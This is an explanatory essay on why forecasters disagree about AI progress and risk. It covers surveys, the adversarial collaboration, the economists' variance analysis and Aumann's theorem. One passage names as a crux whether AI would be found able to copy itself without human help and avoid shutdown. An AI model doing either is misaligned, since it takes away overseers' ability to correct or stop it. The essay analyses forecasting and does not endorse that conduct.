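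An AI system must be able to handle unusual cases before it can do a real job. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that AI can learn this, but often only by doing real tasks inside organisations, which limits how fast it can progress. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, asks whether models trained mostly on games, code and other simulations could become so good at learning that they would need much less practice on the job. Rising scores on programming benchmarks fit both views. A task like booking travel would provide better evidence. If a model that had never trained on that task handled it reliably from the first day, the case for Narayanan's limit would look much weaker.

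Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, has since shortened this forecast considerably. By the November 2026 debate hosted by Patel, Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, although "full automation" and "AGI" may not mean quite the same thing. Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. The other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave more than 50%.

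Erdil said the main difference between him and Kokotajlo was how much they believed in a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, AIs find ways to do more research with a fixed amount of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data, which leads to better AIs that can do the same. If this loop continues for long enough, it could produce something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thought there was too little evidence to be confident of this. Kokotajlo thought companies were already getting close to automating AI research completely, and were slightly more likely than not to do it in 2027. He expected progress to accelerate after that, probably by a lot, in which case weaknesses such as models' need for enormous amounts of data would soon disappear.

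These positions are closer than they sound. Erdil's 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, so a single piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise it to 50%. He and Kokotajlo also agreed that society needs a serious plan in either case. Their forecasts for 2027 differ enough that it may soon be clear whose is more accurate. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year, while Erdil expects AIs that can beat any game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

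Some test results would reduce disagreement between forecasters much more than others. In METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast, and said how various results would change their estimates. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, their median estimates would be close, at 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. Both groups thought it would matter little if AI beat people on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, because many of them already expected this by 2027. The best RE-Bench score passed the human level in 2025.

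### People who start from different places

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute followed up the 2022 tournament with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptical about the danger from AI, and nine of those were superforecasters. The other eleven were experts who were concerned about it, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism community.

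The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The median estimate was initially 0.10% among sceptics and 25% among concerned participants. Over eight weeks, they read background material, wrote to one another and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well. By the end, the median was 0.12% among sceptics and 20% among concerned participants. Some of that change was unrelated to the discussions, as three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

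The participants also searched for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and would do most to change people's estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without human help and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics more, because they gave more weight to demonstrations than to theory, while its absence would worry the concerned participants less, because AI would have improved for years without acquiring these abilities. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the estimates of a typical sceptic and concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

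Many of the other questions mattered mainly to one side. The concerned participants' best cruxes were about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' best cruxes were about lethal technologies and AI systems that try to gain power. Many advances in capability were not strong cruxes, and neither were the near-term economic effects of AI, though people often argue about them.

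Part of the difficulty is how far apart the two sides began. A 0.10% chance is odds of 1 to 999 and a 25% chance is odds of 1 to 3, so evidence would need a likelihood ratio of 333 to bring a sceptic to where the concerned participants started. Suppose that both sides see evidence that they agree is ten times as probable if a catastrophe is coming:

- Sceptic: 1 : 999 × 10 = 10 : 999, or about 1%
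- Concerned participant: 1 : 3 × 10 = 10 : 3, or about 77%

Both observers have updated by the same factor, yet the gap between them has grown from 25 percentage points to 76. A wide gap therefore doesn't show that either side has ignored the evidence.

The sceptics and the concerned participants started from different reference classes. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned participants thought of the arrival of more intelligent species, such as humans, who contributed to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. They were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. It is hard to think of a test result before 2030 that would show which reference class is better.

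The groups were close on some other questions. The median participant on each side gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, and the concerned participants gave 40%. But the concerned participants' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

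### People who are answering different questions

One commenter on the Institute's summary agreed with the concerned participants about extremely bad outcomes, but thought human extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as those outcomes and found the focus on extinction confusing. Two people who shared this commenter's views would appear to disagree by a factor of about five if one gave a probability for extinction and the other gave one for all extremely bad outcomes.

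Similarly, when people argue about AI and the economy, one person may expect slow growth because they think AI will improve slowly, and another because they think companies will be slow to use it. The economist Tom Cunningham concluded in 2025 that people mainly disagreed about how fast AI would improve. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) tested this by surveying 69 economists, along with AI specialists, superforecasters and the public.

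The economists first gave probabilities for three levels of AI capability in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant. In the moderate one, it is an effective collaborator that can do almost any freelance programming job that takes a person five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, they gave these scenarios 39%, 47% and 14%. They disagreed a lot, with a quarter giving the slow scenario less than about 17% and a quarter giving it 60% or more. They then forecast economic growth overall and within each scenario.

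Karger and colleagues combined all these forecasts into one distribution and calculated where its variance came from. For annual US growth in the five years to 2030, the result was:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
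| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Disagreement accounts for only 16.4% of the variance, and about 98% of that share comes from disagreement about AI's economic effects. For the share of adults in the labor force in 2050, disagreement about effects accounts for much more of the variance, 39.7%, while disagreement about AI progress still accounts for only 0.2%.

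The 0.3% is tiny because most of the economists thought AI progress would not change growth much. Their median forecasts were 2.0% a year in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. Suppose two economists accept those figures, but one gives the rapid scenario a 6.7% chance and the other 20%, the lower and upper quartiles in the survey. Their overall growth forecasts will differ by only about 0.13 percentage points. If both thought rapid progress would bring growth of 30% a year, a figure some researchers have discussed, the same disagreement about AI would put their forecasts 3.7 points apart. Cunningham could therefore be right about a debate that includes people who expect explosive growth, even though this panel had few of them.

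The scenarios also combine many abilities. Two economists who both imagined rapid progress may have pictured different systems, and the calculation would count that as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because the economists who departed from the scenarios in their written reasons mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive tasks and slower progress in robotics.

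Each economist's own uncertainty accounts for by far the largest part of the variance in the growth forecasts. Economists with different best guesses therefore often have ranges that mostly overlap, and comparing only their best guesses overstates how much they disagree. The median economist's range for growth was 1.0% to 4.0% overall, and 1.2% to 5.5% in the rapid scenario.

### How far people move

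The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveyed the same people in the summer of 2025 and again in spring 2026 about AI's impact on society by 2040. They answered on the forecaster Nate Silver's ten-level scale, which puts credit cards at level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the experts' average forecast rose by 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' rose by 0.39, from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's by only 0.07. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast.

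A level is a large step, so this is not necessarily stubbornness. A forecaster who moved from 7.1, near the level of credit cards, to 8.0, the level of electricity, would still count among the 74%.

A rough calculation shows how much movement to expect from a well-calibrated forecaster. By 2040, all of the forecaster's uncertainty will be gone. On average, the squares of the changes along the way add up to the variance at the start. The experts' combined forecast in 2026 had a standard deviation of about 1.1 levels. If news arrives at a steady rate over fifteen years, nine months should bring 5% of it, and the typical change is:

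1.1 × √0.05 ≈ 0.25 levels

The experts moved slightly less than this on average and the superforecasters considerably more, so neither group clearly moved too little. The right figure could be lower, because the combined forecast includes disagreement between experts as well as each expert's own uncertainty. It could be higher if those nine months brought unusually important news. The survey closed on 11 May 2026, months before the Navier–Stokes proof and METR's assessment of Anthropic, so neither could have influenced the answers.

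Individual changes are harder to justify. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one. These changes are over four times the typical change, and the same public news should seldom move people's forecasts so far in opposite directions. Many participants may have interpreted a vague scale differently the second time.

### What Aumann's theorem requires

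In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a theorem that seems to rule out lasting disagreement between rational people. Suppose two people have the same prior probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule on whatever each learns. If their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

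Each person's information divides the possible states of the world into groups of states that the person can't tell apart. The proof uses the smallest set that contains the actual state and is made up of whole groups for both people. If it is common knowledge that the first person's probability for an event is p and the second person's is q, then the first person's probability must be p in every one of that person's groups within the set. The event's probability over the whole set is the average of these, weighted by the shared prior, so it is also p. By the same reasoning with the second person's groups, it is q, so p = q.

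The theorem doesn't require people to share their evidence. Suppose Priya and Tom both start with a 50% chance that a system will pass a test, and then each privately sees an independent result. Priya's result has a likelihood ratio of 4, which takes her to 80%, and Tom's has a ratio of ½, which takes him to 33%. If they tell each other only these probabilities, each can work out the other's ratio from the prior they share. The ratios multiply to 2, so both arrive at 67%. If both had seen results with a ratio of 4, they would have gone from 80% to 94%, because each would have gained a second piece of independent evidence.

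This works only if Priya knows where Tom started. If he started at 10%, he would have needed a result with a likelihood ratio of 4.5 to reach 33%, so his low figure would indicate that he had seen good evidence that the system will pass. The adversarial collaboration suggests that a common prior is the assumption that fails most badly in arguments about AI, because its two groups began with different views of how the world usually changes.

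People don't always follow Bayes' rule either. Depending on the question, 11% to 21% of the economists in Karger and colleagues' study gave inconsistent forecasts, although the researchers' curve fitting may explain some of these cases. The theorem also applies only to people discussing the same event, so it doesn't cover comparisons between one person's estimate of the chance of extinction and another's estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

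Mowshowitz uses reasoning like Aumann's to argue that METR's assessment should not have surprised anyone. People inside AI companies had long said that what they knew pointed to short timelines. Listeners who updated on those statements, even without seeing the private data, would have had little left to change in November. Mowshowitz himself made only minor changes. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, by contrast, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

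Listeners can infer someone's evidence from their conclusion only if they know what that person would have said without the evidence. People who already expect fast progress are more likely to join AI companies, and many of them would have predicted short timelines anyway. METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, so its conclusion was more informative than another warning from inside an AI company.

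### Whether to move towards an equally informed person

Philosophers have a related debate about what to do when someone just as well informed and capable disagrees with you. David Christensen, who thinks people should usually move towards each other's views, gives the example of friends splitting a restaurant bill. You work out that each person owes $43, and a friend who is equally good at arithmetic gets $45. You can't assume your friend made the mistake merely because your answers differ, so you should become much less confident in yours.

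Thomas Kelly objects that this can give too little weight to the original evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance, and one person says 20% while the other misreads it and says 80%. If both move to 50%, the person who reasoned well ends up with a worse estimate, and how well each person reasoned has no effect on the result. Kelly thinks a peer's opinion is some evidence, but that people still have to weigh it together with the original evidence.

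Christensen's argument is more persuasive when, as in the restaurant bill example, both people accept the method and either could have made a mistake. Two forecasters who extend the same benchmark trend and get different dates should each suspect their own work as much as the other's. The argument helps less with the adversarial collaboration, where the groups disagreed about the method itself. Even the meaning of "halfway" is unclear there. The plain average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, but the geometric mean of the odds, which moves both sides by the same factor, gives a probability of only 1.7%.

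People who move towards their peers' views also need to know why those peers hold them. In the adversarial collaboration, a highly informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would become more or less worried about AI. It makes sense to follow peers who have changed their minds because of new evidence. But if each person mostly watches the others, a whole group can change its forecast because of something only one member has seen.
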